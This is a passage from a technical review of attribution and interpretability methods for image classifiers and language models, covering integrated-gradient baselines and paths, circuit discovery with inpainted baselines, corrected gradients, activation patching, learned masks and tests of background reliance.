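Guided integrated gradients (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) keeps the baseline but changes the path. On a straight path, all pixels change together, so a pixel that is irrelevant to the class can accumulate large gradients in regions where the output happens to be steep. The guided method changes the pixels with the smallest current gradients first, in the hope that the other pixels' gradients will no longer be large when their turn comes.

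This rule does not inherently favour the object. For $F = 0.1\,x_1 + x_1 x_2$ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the straight line gives $x_1$ a credit of 0.6 and $x_2$ a credit of 0.5. The guided path moves $x_2$ first, because its slope at the start is 0 while that of $x_1$ is 0.1. As a result, $x_2$ gets no credit and $x_1$ gets the full 1.1. This improves the attribution if $x_1$ is the object and worsens it if $x_1$ is the background. The guided path also cannot help with a black object on a black baseline, because a pixel that starts and ends at the same value never changes along the path.

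Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, choose the whole path at once, not step by step. They measure a path's length by how much the model's output changes along it, so paths through steep regions count as longer, and they take the shortest path.

### Paths near the data manifold

Half-faded photographs and photographs in which only some pixels have changed are unlike ordinary photographs. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) therefore runs the path through the compressed space of a variational autoencoder. Every point $z$ in that space decodes to an image $g(z)$, so the path consists of images that the decoder can produce.

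They look for the path along which the decoded image changes as little as possible in total. If points $z_0, \dots, z_T$ divide the path into $T$ steps, the quantity to minimise is

$$E = \frac{T}{2} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \|g(z_{i+1}) - g(z_i)\|^2$$

The endpoints stay fixed. Gradient descent on $E$ moves each point between them by

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\, J_i^\top \big(g(z_{i+1}) - 2g(z_i) + g(z_{i-1})\big)$$

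where $J_i$ is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at $z_i$ and $\eta$ is a step size. Each update pulls a decoded image towards the average of its two neighbours, as far as the decoder allows. Zaher and colleagues used a slightly modified version of an existing algorithm of this type. They then applied the general path formula to the decoded images.

They tested the method on photographs of pets and flowers. Infidelity is the squared error in predicting from the scores how the output will respond to a random change in the image. It fell from 7.65 with ordinary integrated gradients to 1.86 with the new method for pets, and from 15.26 to 3.46 for flowers. The largest change in the scores after a small change to the image also fell, from 0.87 to 0.17 for pets and from 0.74 to 0.21 for flowers.

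The experimental set-up contributed to these large gains. Zaher and colleagues trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the decoded path stayed close to their training images. The path still began at a black image, which the autoencoder could reproduce only because the researchers had added black and white images to its training data. The measurements leave out a simpler method that takes a straight line through the compressed space, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the curved path. They also leave out the share of the scores that fell on the object.

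In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue that the path guided integrated gradients follows in pixel space still leaves the data manifold. They too build the path in a compressed space, using an autoencoder, and decode each point.

### Separating the two choices

Methods that use image generators often change the baseline and the path together. Kavak and Wachinger tested the two changes separately, using a flow-matching model called PixelDiT and a diffusion model as the generators. Running either generator backwards from a photograph produces a noise image, which can serve as the baseline, and a curved path between the two images. They ran the tests on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using ImageNet and collections of pet and flower photographs.

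The table gives averages for some of the methods. In the deletion test, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring pixels first and tracked the class probability, so lower values are better. In the insertion test, they restored those pixels first, so higher values are better. The last column gives the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lay on the object, for ImageNet and the pets.

| Baseline | Path | Deletion | Insertion | Top pixel on object |
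|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Straight | 0.264 | 0.277 | 70.9% |
| Black | Guided | 0.227 | 0.261 | 82.0% |
| Real photographs | Straight | 0.174 | 0.372 | 77.4% |
| Noise from PixelDiT | Curved | 0.136 | 0.335 | 79.2% |
| One random noise image | Straight | 0.127 | 0.347 | 80.6% |
| Sixteen random noise images | Straight | 0.090 | 0.458 | 85.1% |

The top pixel fell on the object more often with the guided path than with the straight path, but the insertion result was slightly worse. Expected gradients (the third row) improved on the black baseline in all three columns.

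Curved paths did not consistently improve the results. Across 48 comparisons, replacing the diffusion model's path with a straight line between the same two images improved the result 33 times and worsened it 3 times. For PixelDiT, the straight line was better 10 times and worse 13 times. Using another photograph's noise image as the baseline improved the deletion result in all 12 settings, so matching each photograph to its own baseline did not help either.

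Kavak and Wachinger also compared averaging over 16 noise baselines with averaging over 16 random paths from one baseline, using the same amount of computation for each. Averaging over baselines did better in 40 of 48 comparisons. For these methods, then, the choice of baseline mattered more than the shape of the path.

The deletion and insertion tests may overstate the advantage of noise baselines because they replace pixels with the average colour of the training images. That colour is far from black and close to the mid-grey around which the noise baselines vary. The location figures do not have this bias. Kavak and Wachinger did not test autoencoder-based methods, so the gains that Zaher and colleagues reported still need the same kind of check.

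### Weighting the links between neurons

The same choices arise when the output is another neuron. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) maps how neurons in one layer of a convolutional network affect a neuron in a later layer. For a target neuron $a$, it collects the 50 image patches that activate $a$ most. It then scores each earlier neuron by integrated gradients, with $a$'s activation as the output, a zero baseline and 50 steps, and sums the scores over all positions and patches. It keeps the neurons with the largest absolute scores, usually 16, and rescales the scores so that their absolute values sum to 1.

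The scores were tested by removing random groups of up to 50 earlier neurons and counting how many of the target neuron's 50 top patches stayed the same. If the scores are good, removing high-scoring neurons should change the top patches most. When single neurons were removed, the correlation between score and effect was above 0.6 in every layer tested in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, but it fell as the groups grew.

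They then ran the same test with six other methods on the last ten layers of each network:

- the plain gradient
- SmoothGrad
- guided backpropagation, which also blocks negative gradients at each ReLU
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers by fixed rules
- Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over random points between baselines and the input
- knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each neuron with an artificial copy

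Integrated gradients had the highest correlations. Gradient SHAP's were about as high, and those for knockoffs were much lower. Integrated gradients also ran faster than SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP. The result supports using integration rather than a single gradient, but it is weaker evidence about the baseline, because removing a neuron is much like setting it to zero and the test therefore suits scores that measure from zero. The test also covered only ten target neurons.

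The selected neurons did include some that responded to background. In ResNet-50's "bee" class, Cao and colleagues found one group that responded to bees, one to pink petals and one to green backgrounds. Many photographs that the network had wrongly labelled "bee" strongly activated the last two groups. When the neurons in these groups were switched off, the network no longer predicted "bee", while switching off random neurons hardly changed the probability, so the background neurons' scores reflected a real effect on the prediction in these photographs.

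### Baselines with the object removed

A black image or a different photograph changes the background as well as the object, so the natural baseline for measuring what the object contributes is the same photograph with the object removed. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) builds its method, Vi-CD, on pairs of photographs with and without the object. The pairs come from ForAug, a version of ImageNet in which software has cut out each object and another model has filled the hole with plausible background (inpainting).

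The two-pixel suppressor example shows why this baseline is attractive. Its classifier is $f = x_1 - 1.6\,x_2$, where the background pixel $x_2$ helps cancel noise in the object pixel $x_1$. For an image of (1.8, 0.5), the output is 1, and a black baseline gives scores of 1.8 and −0.8. An ideal inpainting model would fill pixel 1 with the value best predicted from the background, which is $1.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. With a baseline of (0.8, 0.5), the object pixel scores 1 and the background pixel scores 0.

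Vi-CD looks for a circuit made of edges, the connections along which one attention head or MLP contributes to the input of a later one. To keep the number of edges manageable, all the heads in a layer share one input. The search for a class works as follows:

1. Take 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly, with their object-free versions.
2. Run the network on both versions and record what each component contributes.
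3. Replace the contribution along one edge with the one from the object-free version, and measure the change in the class score.
4. If the change is below a threshold, leave the replacement in place and drop the edge from the circuit. Otherwise keep the edge. Then test the next one.

At any stage, component $v$ receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\big]$$

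where $r_u(x)$ is the contribution of component $u$ for the photograph, $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is its contribution for the object-free version, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. A component that responds only to the shared background contributes the same in both runs, so its edges drop out.

#### Comparison with gradient scores

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with edge attribution patching and its integrated version, two gradient methods from language-model research. The integrated version averages the gradient over 3, 5 or 10 points between the two inputs. The researchers measured faithfulness as the share of photographs of the class that the network still classified correctly with only the circuit's edges intact.

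On a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, Vi-CD's circuits kept almost all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and the number of points along the path made little difference. Edge attribution patching with a single gradient was barely better than removing edges at random. The methods ranked in the same order on OpenCLIP.

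This is strong evidence that gradients estimate the effects of edges poorly in these networks. Part of Vi-CD's advantage may come from testing edges in sequence, since it can drop one of two redundant edges and then detect that the other has become essential. This requires at least one patching test per edge. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of the inpainted baseline, because Żukowska and colleagues did not repeat the search with black or average images.

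The circuits also varied between runs that used different sets of 128 photographs of the same class. Two circuits typically shared 60% to 80% of the edges found in either, and about a third of the edges appeared in at least 90% of runs. Larger sets gave more consistent circuits, and Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the remaining variation reflects real redundancy in the network.

They also used the method to study CLIP's tendency to be misled by written words, with pairs of photographs that differed only in added text. Weakening the text's effect along the circuit's edges cut the success rate of large-text attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Accuracy fell more, by about seven percentage points, for text around the border. Doing the same along other edges stopped the attacks only after badly damaging accuracy. These circuits therefore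 control the behaviour, though here the researchers could make exact pairs without inpainting.

#### What inpainting can get wrong

An object-free baseline hides any use the classifier makes of the background. If a classifier recognised huskies only by the snow, removing the dog would leave the class score unchanged, so Vi-CD would drop every edge. The empty circuit would still classify every photograph correctly because the object-free version still contains the snow. A small, accurate circuit therefore explains the object's effect, which may be only part of the prediction. The accuracy of the empty circuit would show how often the background alone is enough for a correct classification.

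The background also cancels only outside the hole. If a dog covers 40% of a picture of a lawn and the model fills the hole with grass, the activation of a neuron that measures the amount of grass rises from 0.6 to 1. The neuron can then receive a score even though the original lawn has not changed.

The cut-out can be wrong. A mask that misses the dog's shadow or reflection leaves evidence of the dog in the baseline, which then cancels along with the background. A mask that is too large removes some of the lawn. The inpainting model may also fill the hole with something that belongs in the scene, such as a second boat in a harbour, or leave faint traces that the classifier detects. In each case the scores correctly measure the difference between the image and the baseline, but that difference is no longer just the object.

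## Corrected gradients, interventions and learned masks

Methods that improve the baseline or path still use the network's ordinary gradients. Researchers have also tried correcting the gradients during backpropagation, measuring effects directly by changing activations, and training a ranking of neurons or other components.

### Noise from attention and normalisation

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, explain why gradients are noisier in transformers by writing each layer as

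$$F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$$

where $X$ holds the tokens, $L(X)$ the weights that the layer applies to them, and $B$ a constant. In a fully connected layer the weights are the same for every image. In an attention layer they depend on the image, because the layer computes its attention weights from the tokens. A normalisation layer divides each token by the standard deviation of the token's own coordinates, so its divisor depends on the image too.

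By the product rule, the slope of such a layer is the sum of $L(X)$ and a term that comes from how $L(X)$ changes with $X$. The second term can be much larger than the first. For example, if a layer multiplies its input $x$ by $1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the multiplier is always within 1% of 1, so the output is almost equal to $x$, but near $x = 1$ the slope swings between about −9 and 11.

Normalisation can also give a background neuron a misleading score. Take a simplified layer with two neurons and the output

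$$F = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}$$

where $x_1 = 3$ responds to the object and $x_2 = 4$ to the background. The output is 0.6. Gradient times activation gives the object neuron 0.384 and the background neuron −0.384, so the two seem equally important. The scores always add up to zero here, because doubling both activations leaves the output unchanged. If we instead hold the divisor fixed at 5, the object neuron scores 0.6 and the background neuron scores 0.

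### Changing what the backward pass returns

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant. RelP is a single-pass version of LRP that changes the backward pass of a language model. It holds the attention weights fixed, so it assigns no relevance to neurons that affect the output only by changing those weights.

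AttnLRP lets the gradient pass through the attention weights as well, and halves it at both the query–key product and the product of attention weights and values. GIM is based on the idea that the softmax, which turns query–key products into attention weights, often saturates, so it uses a softer version of the softmax in the backward pass.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared these rules on 12 combinations of language model and task. They ranked each model's attention heads and MLP blocks, kept the top of the ranking, and replaced the activations of the rest with their values from a contrasting prompt. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained as the share of components kept rose from 0.1% to 100%, and used the area under this curve as the ranking's score. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

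Attribution patching averaged 0.46, RelP 0.72, GIM 1.31 and AttnLRP 1.32, all with one backward pass per pair of prompts. Integrated gradients needed ten passes to reach 1.30. Holding attention fixed therefore seems to discard useful information, at least in language models. A rule that kept total attribution constant through the softmax scored only 0.56, so keeping the total constant does not by itself ensure a high score.

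LibraGrad, the correction that made neuron circuits in a ViT more faithful, removes or rescales paths in the backward pass to balance the flow of gradients. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested it on four large vision transformers by adding it to IxG+, a form of gradient times activation that combines several layers. The insertion score minus the deletion score rose for every model, including from −5.5 to 19.2 for the ViT and from 8.7 to 31.0 for CLIP.

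LibraGrad did not improve the location of the highest-scoring pixel as consistently. The share of images in which this pixel fell on the object rose from 31% to 51% in the ViT and from 11% to 39% in DeiT3, but dropped from 49% to 37% in CLIP and from 40% to 36% in DINOv2. A correction can therefore make a map more faithful without moving its peak towards the object.

A corrected gradient can also hide a real effect. In the normalisation example, ablating the background neuron raises the output from 0.6 to 1, because the divisor shrinks. The plain gradient roughly predicts this rise, but the fixed-divisor version gives the neuron a score of zero. However, only the fixed-divisor version gets the object neuron's effect right.

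These rules also don't help with suppressors. A linear classifier has no attention or normalisation to correct, so the rules leave the background pixel's score unchanged in the two-pixel example. PatternLocal can remove such scores only because it uses the training data.

### DAVE

Wróbel and colleagues keep $L(X)$ and discard the part of the gradient that comes from changes in $L(X)$. If $W$ is the product of these weights over all the layers, their attribution map is

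$$\mathrm{DAVE}(X) = X \odot \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\,\epsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(X + \epsilon))\big)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is a small rotation, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The computation has four steps:

1. Add slight noise to the photograph and rotate it by a random angle of up to 20 degrees.
2. Run the network forward and backward, holding the attention weights, normalisation divisors and other input-dependent factors at their current values.
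3. Rotate the resulting map back.
4. Average 50 such maps and multiply by the pixel values.

DAVE rotates the image to remove a grid pattern caused by cutting it into patches. The grid stays in place when the image turns, so rotating the maps back and averaging them blurs the grid, while patterns that follow the object line up again. With 50 samples, DAVE takes about as much compute as integrated gradients with 50 steps.

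On ImageNet photographs, 78.6% of DAVE's attribution for a ViT-B fell inside the object's bounding box, compared with 55.3% for gradient times input, 58.5% for integrated gradients and 80.8% for C-LRP, an older relevance method. DAVE had the highest share on three other transformers, but beat the best alternative by only 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points. In all four models, DAVE's highest-scoring point fell on the object more often than any other method's, in 51% to 66% of images.

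Averaging over noise does not explain the gain by itself, because SmoothGrad also averages over noise and scored about the same as gradient times input. Wróbel and colleagues also removed pixels in order from least to most important, and the class probability fell most slowly with DAVE's ranking in both models shown. All these tests evaluated pixel maps. Like RelP, DAVE holds the attention weights fixed, so a version adapted to choose neurons could miss those that direct attention.

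### Ablation and patching as selection rules

Direct intervention avoids the approximation in a gradient. The effect of neuron $j$ is

$$E_j = F(A) - F(A_j \leftarrow r)$$

where $A$ holds the original activations and $r$ is the replacement value, which is fixed in ablation and comes from another input in activation patching.

Each measurement gives the exact effect of only one change. Removing neurons one at a time misses those that can compensate for each other's removal, and restoring them one at a time misses those that work only together.

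In a comparison by Arora and colleagues, ranking components by the effect of replacing each one in the intact model gave an average score of 1.15, while ranking them by the effect of restoring each one gave 0.28, barely better than chance. Both rankings took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes per task. They still did worse than integrated gradients, so measuring each component's effect exactly doesn't guarantee choosing a good group.

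A neuron's contribution can also depend on the information that attention heads bring to it. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) therefore first find the heads that a vision-language model most needs for a task. They then score each neuron by how much its contribution to the right answer falls when they disrupt those heads. This needs no gradients, and once they know the heads, they can score all the neurons together with a fixed number of extra forward passes.

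### Critical pathways

Pruning selects neurons as a group by searching for the smallest set that leaves the network's output unchanged. Earlier work used it to find the "critical pathway" behind a prediction, but *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) showed that in convolutional networks such a set can consist largely of neurons that had nothing to do with the original prediction.

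The problem arises because removing an active neuron can switch on a later one. Suppose neuron $a$ responds to the object, $u$ responds to the background, and a later neuron $r$ combines them:

$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - a), \qquad F = a + 2r$$

With $a = 2$ and $u = 1$, neuron $r$ is inactive and the output is 2. If pruning removes $a$, $r$ rises to 1 and the output is still 2, so the background neuron and $r$ reproduce the prediction without the object neuron. Ablating $a$ alone would also make it seem unimportant. In this example, gradient times activation correctly scores $a$ at 2 and the other two neurons at 0.

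To show how far this could go, Khakzar and colleagues designed a pruning algorithm that removed only active neurons, starting with the least important. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs until 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of those had been inactive on the original photograph, but this figure is not typical of pruning because the algorithm was built to fail. With an existing method that learned a gate for each neuron, about 8% of the selected neurons were inactive when all the gates started fully open, and the share was higher when they started at random values.

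The paper's alternative was to rank neurons by their contribution to the original output. One version used the absolute value of gradient times activation, and the other used integrated gradients from zero with 50 steps. Both give inactive neurons a score of zero, so neither can select them.

Khakzar and colleagues then generated images that activated the network while only 2% of its neurons could respond. In one example, based on a photograph of figs, the images from the contribution-based pathways showed figs, whereas those from most of the pruned pathways looked like noise. In another, based on a photograph of a bird, the top contribution-based neuron responded to the bird's eye.

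In a broader test, they computed pixel maps from the chosen pathways, removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the classifier. The maps identified useful pixels much better than gradient times input or integrated gradients applied directly to the pixels, and about as well as Grad-CAM. This supports choosing neurons by contribution, but only indirectly, because the test removed pixels rather than ablating the neurons.

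### Patching image patches into a blank image

Causal Attribution via Activation Patching (CAAP) uses patching to find which parts of an image matter to a vision transformer. Izadi and colleagues argue that covering one patch can understate its importance when other patches carry the same evidence. Pasting a single patch into a blank picture has a different problem, because the network no longer sees the context that gave the patch its meaning. CAAP therefore transfers the patch's activations, which already include some of that context:

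1. Run the network on the photograph and on a blank white image, and store the activations from both.
2. Choose a patch and take the tokens for the 3-by-3 block around it.
3. In the run on the blank image, replace those tokens with the ones from the photograph, from the first layer to about two-thirds of the way through the network.
4. Continue to the output and record the class score.
5. Repeat for every patch.

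Scoring the patches would normally take one forward pass per patch. Izadi and colleagues give each patch its own copy of the class token, so they can score all the patches in a single, somewhat larger pass after the ordinary one.

They stop two-thirds of the way through because attention shifts towards the background in later layers. In the four networks, attention between patches of the same object peaked in the middle layers, after which object patches attended more to the background. Transferring activations from later layers would therefore mix in more information from elsewhere in the picture, and the faithfulness scores fell when they tried it.

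The table shows how well the maps matched hand-labelled objects. The first figure in each cell measures how well high scores pick out the object's pixels, and the second how well low scores pick out the background. The third is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring pixel was on the object. Higher is better for all three.

| Method | ViT | CLIP | DINOv2 | DeiT3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
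| IxG+ with LibraGrad | 49.0 / 74.4 / 50.8 | 51.1 / 77.9 / 36.7 | 38.7 / 71.2 / 35.9 | 56.5 / 80.7 / 39.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.8 / 78.8 / 50.0 | 53.3 / 75.3 / 56.3 | 50.1 / 77.5 / 43.8 | 67.3 / 85.6 / 70.3 |
| CAAP | 63.4 / 83.4 / 73.4 | 66.4 / 84.9 / 74.2 | 52.8 / 76.7 / 41.4 | 71.2 / 86.9 / 82.8 |

CAAP was the best of the ten methods on all three measures for the ViT, CLIP and DeiT3. For DINOv2, it had the best foreground score, but other methods did slightly better on the background and the top pixel. Those gaps are within the margin of error, which is about four points for the top pixel. CAAP also had the best difference between insertion and deletion for every model except DeiT3, where LibraGrad did better.

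The DINOv2 result may reflect object information in background tokens. If a lawn token contains information about the dog, inserting it into a blank image could raise the score for "dog". CAAP would then correctly give that token a high score, even though the map would mark the lawn. CAAP also tests one small block at a time, so it can miss evidence that depends on a combination of distant patches. It ranks places in the image rather than neurons.

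### Learned masks

A learned mask selects components as a group. Each component has a weight that determines how much of its original activation it keeps, and training adjusts these weights so that the model still gives the right answer with many components replaced. Older methods penalize the number of components kept and need a separate training run for each circuit size.

Matryoshka attribution (MAttr) trains one ranking for all sizes. It uses pairs of inputs with different answers, and every component $H$ starts with a score $s_H$ of zero. Each training step then works as follows:

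1. Choose a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights $\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $c_k$ is the constant that makes the weights add up to $k$.
3. Run the model on the first input, setting each component to $\alpha_H$ times its own value plus $(1 - \alpha_H)$ times its value on the second input.
4. Measure how strongly the model prefers the first input's answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to strengthen that preference.

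Raising $k$ raises every weight, so each smaller selection sits inside the larger ones, like Russian dolls. After training, the scores give the ranking.

Arora and colleagues proved that after one step of ordinary gradient descent, MAttr's expected scores are integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path, minus their average over all components. Later steps differ because low-scoring components are by then mostly replaced, so the gradient measures what each component adds to those that currently score highly. MAttr can therefore account for redundancy and interaction between components.

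Across the 12 combinations of model and task, MAttr averaged 2.06 with 500 backward passes, compared with 1.32 for AttnLRP. Without learning, MAttr scored 1.33, so the improvement came from the later training steps. Training ten times as long raised the average to 2.30.

Arora and colleagues also ranked individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on eight grammar and arithmetic tasks. The table shows the averages. The area score is the same measure as before. The compactness score measures how often the model still prefers the right answer, with much more weight on small circuits.

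| Ranking of MLP neurons | Area score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| MAttr, all sizes equally likely in training | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| MAttr, small sizes more likely in training | 3.90 | 0.62 |

A circuit that exactly reproduced the model's preference at every size would have an area score of about 1. A score of 6 means that the selected neurons favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does, probably because the ranking puts neurons that oppose the answer last. MAttr's training rewards the quantity that the area score measures. Compactness is the fairer comparison for someone who wants a short list of neurons, and on that measure integrated gradients beat the default version of MAttr and came close to the other version.

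The evidence for image classifiers comes from a single photograph of a dog and a cat. Arora and colleagues trained MAttr for about 30 seconds to rank the photograph's 196 patches by how much they favoured a dog class over a cat class in a ViT-B. The dog's face and paws scored highest and the cat's face and ears lowest. When the top 2% of patches were kept and each of the others was replaced with its average colour, the model's top prediction was the dog's breed. The test ranked patches, so it doesn't show whether MAttr would rank object neurons above background neurons.

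### Replacement values and the data manifold

Ablation, patching and masks can all push activations off the data manifold, which is also a weakness of raw gradients. The measured effect is then real, but it may come from a network state that no photograph produces. The risk depends partly on the replacement value.

Zero is a natural baseline for a single ReLU neuron. Khakzar and colleagues argue that an inactive neuron means its pattern is absent, whereas a black pixel does not mean anything is missing. The argument is weaker for a neuron active in every photograph, and for the coordinates of a transformer's tokens, where zero has no special meaning.

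Replacing an activation with its mean keeps it within the usual range, but the mean itself may never occur. Suppose a neuron $b$ is 2 in half of all photographs and 4 in the rest, and it affects the output through

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - |b - 3|)$$

This term is zero at both 2 and 4, so the neuron never affects a prediction on a real photograph, but setting it to its mean of 3 changes the output by 1. Wang and colleagues instead replace an attention head's output with the mean of the other heads in its layer. They state that this causes fewer unnatural activations than replacing it with zeros.

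Resampling replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another real input. The neuron can take that value, but the resulting combination of activations can still be impossible. For example, if two neurons always have equal activations, resampling only one of them can make them differ. As with object-free baselines, a component that is equally active on both inputs gets no credit, even if the network depends on it.

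The choice of replacement values can change which method looks best. When Arora and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of values from the contrasting prompt, the gradient methods that had done well lost much of their advantage. AttnLRP did much better than expected gradients, although the two had scored almost the same before. MAttr did well with both kinds of replacement, but they trained it separately for each. A ranking of neurons is therefore valid only for the kinds of replacement under which it has tested well.

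CAAP was less sensitive to the choice of blank image. Izadi and colleagues tried black, white, average-coloured and noisy ones, and found that the faithfulness scores barely changed and the position of the top pixel varied modestly.

#### An illusion in patching subspaces

Patching a direction in activation space, instead of a whole neuron or layer, can produce an effect through a route that the network does not normally use. In a simple example, the input $x$ is 1 or −1, the three hidden neurons have activations $(x, x, 0)$, and the output is

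$$F = h_1 + 2h_3$$

The output equals $x$, and only the first neuron contributes to it. The second neuron follows the input but has no effect on the output. The third would strongly affect the output if it were active, but it never is.

Suppose we patch the component along the direction $(0, 1, 1)$ from the run with $x = -1$ into the run with $x = 1$. The activations change from $(1, 1, 0)$ to $(1, 0, -1)$, and the output flips from 1 to −1. The patch leaves the first neuron unchanged and uses the variation in the second to switch on the third, yet the direction appears to carry the information that the network uses. Patching the full activation of the second neuron, the third neuron or both would have left the output at 1.

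Researchers found a direction like this in a language model by searching for one that changed which name the model predicted. Patching that direction within one MLP layer weakened the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the entire layer slightly strengthened it. The same search also found such a direction in a layer with random weights.

In an image classifier, the second neuron could respond to snow but have no influence on the class. Patching along a combined direction would then wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on snow. Patching whole neurons avoids this particular illusion, but SAE features are directions and could be affected. It is a warning sign if patching a direction has a strong effect but patching the whole layer has little or none.

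## Checking whether the attribution or the classifier is at fault

Better baselines, corrected gradients and learned masks all change how much of the score falls on the background, but they can't show whether the classifier relies on the background. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, a map that marks the snow is right, and a correction that moves the scores onto the dog makes the map worse. A researcher therefore needs to measure the classifier's reliance on the background without using attribution before blaming the attribution.

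### How much classifiers use the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers rely on backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and made several versions of each photograph. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class, and in Mixed-Rand it comes from a photograph of a random class. Cutting and pasting damages both versions in the same way, so the gap in accuracy between them measures the effect of class information in the background.

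A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 96.2% accurate on the original photographs, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6 percentage points between the two mixed sets. That gap was 6 to 14 points across the five ImageNet-trained networks and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. The ResNet-50's larger drop, from 96.2% on the originals to 82.3% on Mixed-Same, must have other causes. Rough cut-outs are one, and suppressors could be another, because a pasted object no longer shares its lighting with the background.

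Backgrounds alone also carried a lot of class information. Networks trained only on backgrounds classified ordinary photographs correctly 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Xiao and colleagues estimated that a network trained on the original photographs needed the background for about 35% of them, meaning that it labelled the photograph correctly but mislabelled the same object on a random background. Some of those errors may have happened because the new background misled the network, not because the original was missing. In a worst-case test, they found a background that made the network predict the background's class for 87.5% of the objects.

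Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, left objects in place and added random noise to either the object or the background. They used RIVAL10, their collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with hand-drawn masks for each object and for attributes such as wheels and floppy ears. If $a_{bg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{fg}$ the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

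$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the measure runs from −1 (only background noise matters) to 1 (only object noise matters). A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise scores $0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33$.

Most networks depended more on the object, but for ships and birds many were more sensitive to noise in the background. Surprisingly, adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of all the groups. Adversarial training gives cleaner gradients, but here it made networks rely relatively more on the background, so a clean map is not evidence that a classifier depends on the object. Grad-CAM maps did not show the difference either, since their overlap with the object was similar across groups with very different measured sensitivities.

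In the more recent *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, though none newer than 2023. After an inpainting model removed the object from photographs, six representative classifiers still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. Placing the object on a plain or noisy background instead lowered their accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points.

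Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects into 260 of these emptied scenes, which gave about 954,000 images. They ranked each pairing by how different the object's class was from the class the scene originally contained, measuring the difference from the final-layer weights of ten classifiers. For every classifier, accuracy was lower on the least similar pairings than on the most similar, by 9 to 19 points. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after adjusting for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of individual cut-outs and scenes. In 76 of the 260 scenes, however, accuracy tended to rise as the classes became less similar.

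These classifiers rely mainly on the object, but the background also affects their predictions. Some attribution to the background is therefore correct, though a map that puts most of its weight there probably overstates the background's role in a typical photograph. Averages like these can't show whether the attribution is correct for a particular photograph or neuron.

### Randomising the network

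If an attribution map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this in two ways. The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down until the whole network is random, or one layer at a time, and compares each resulting map with the original. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

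The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which needs no network.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a viewer could still make out the bird in the maps after several layers had become random, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, so the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so multiplying them by any gradient leaves a map in the shape of the digit. Such a map can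 look convincing and centred on the object for reasons unrelated to the network.

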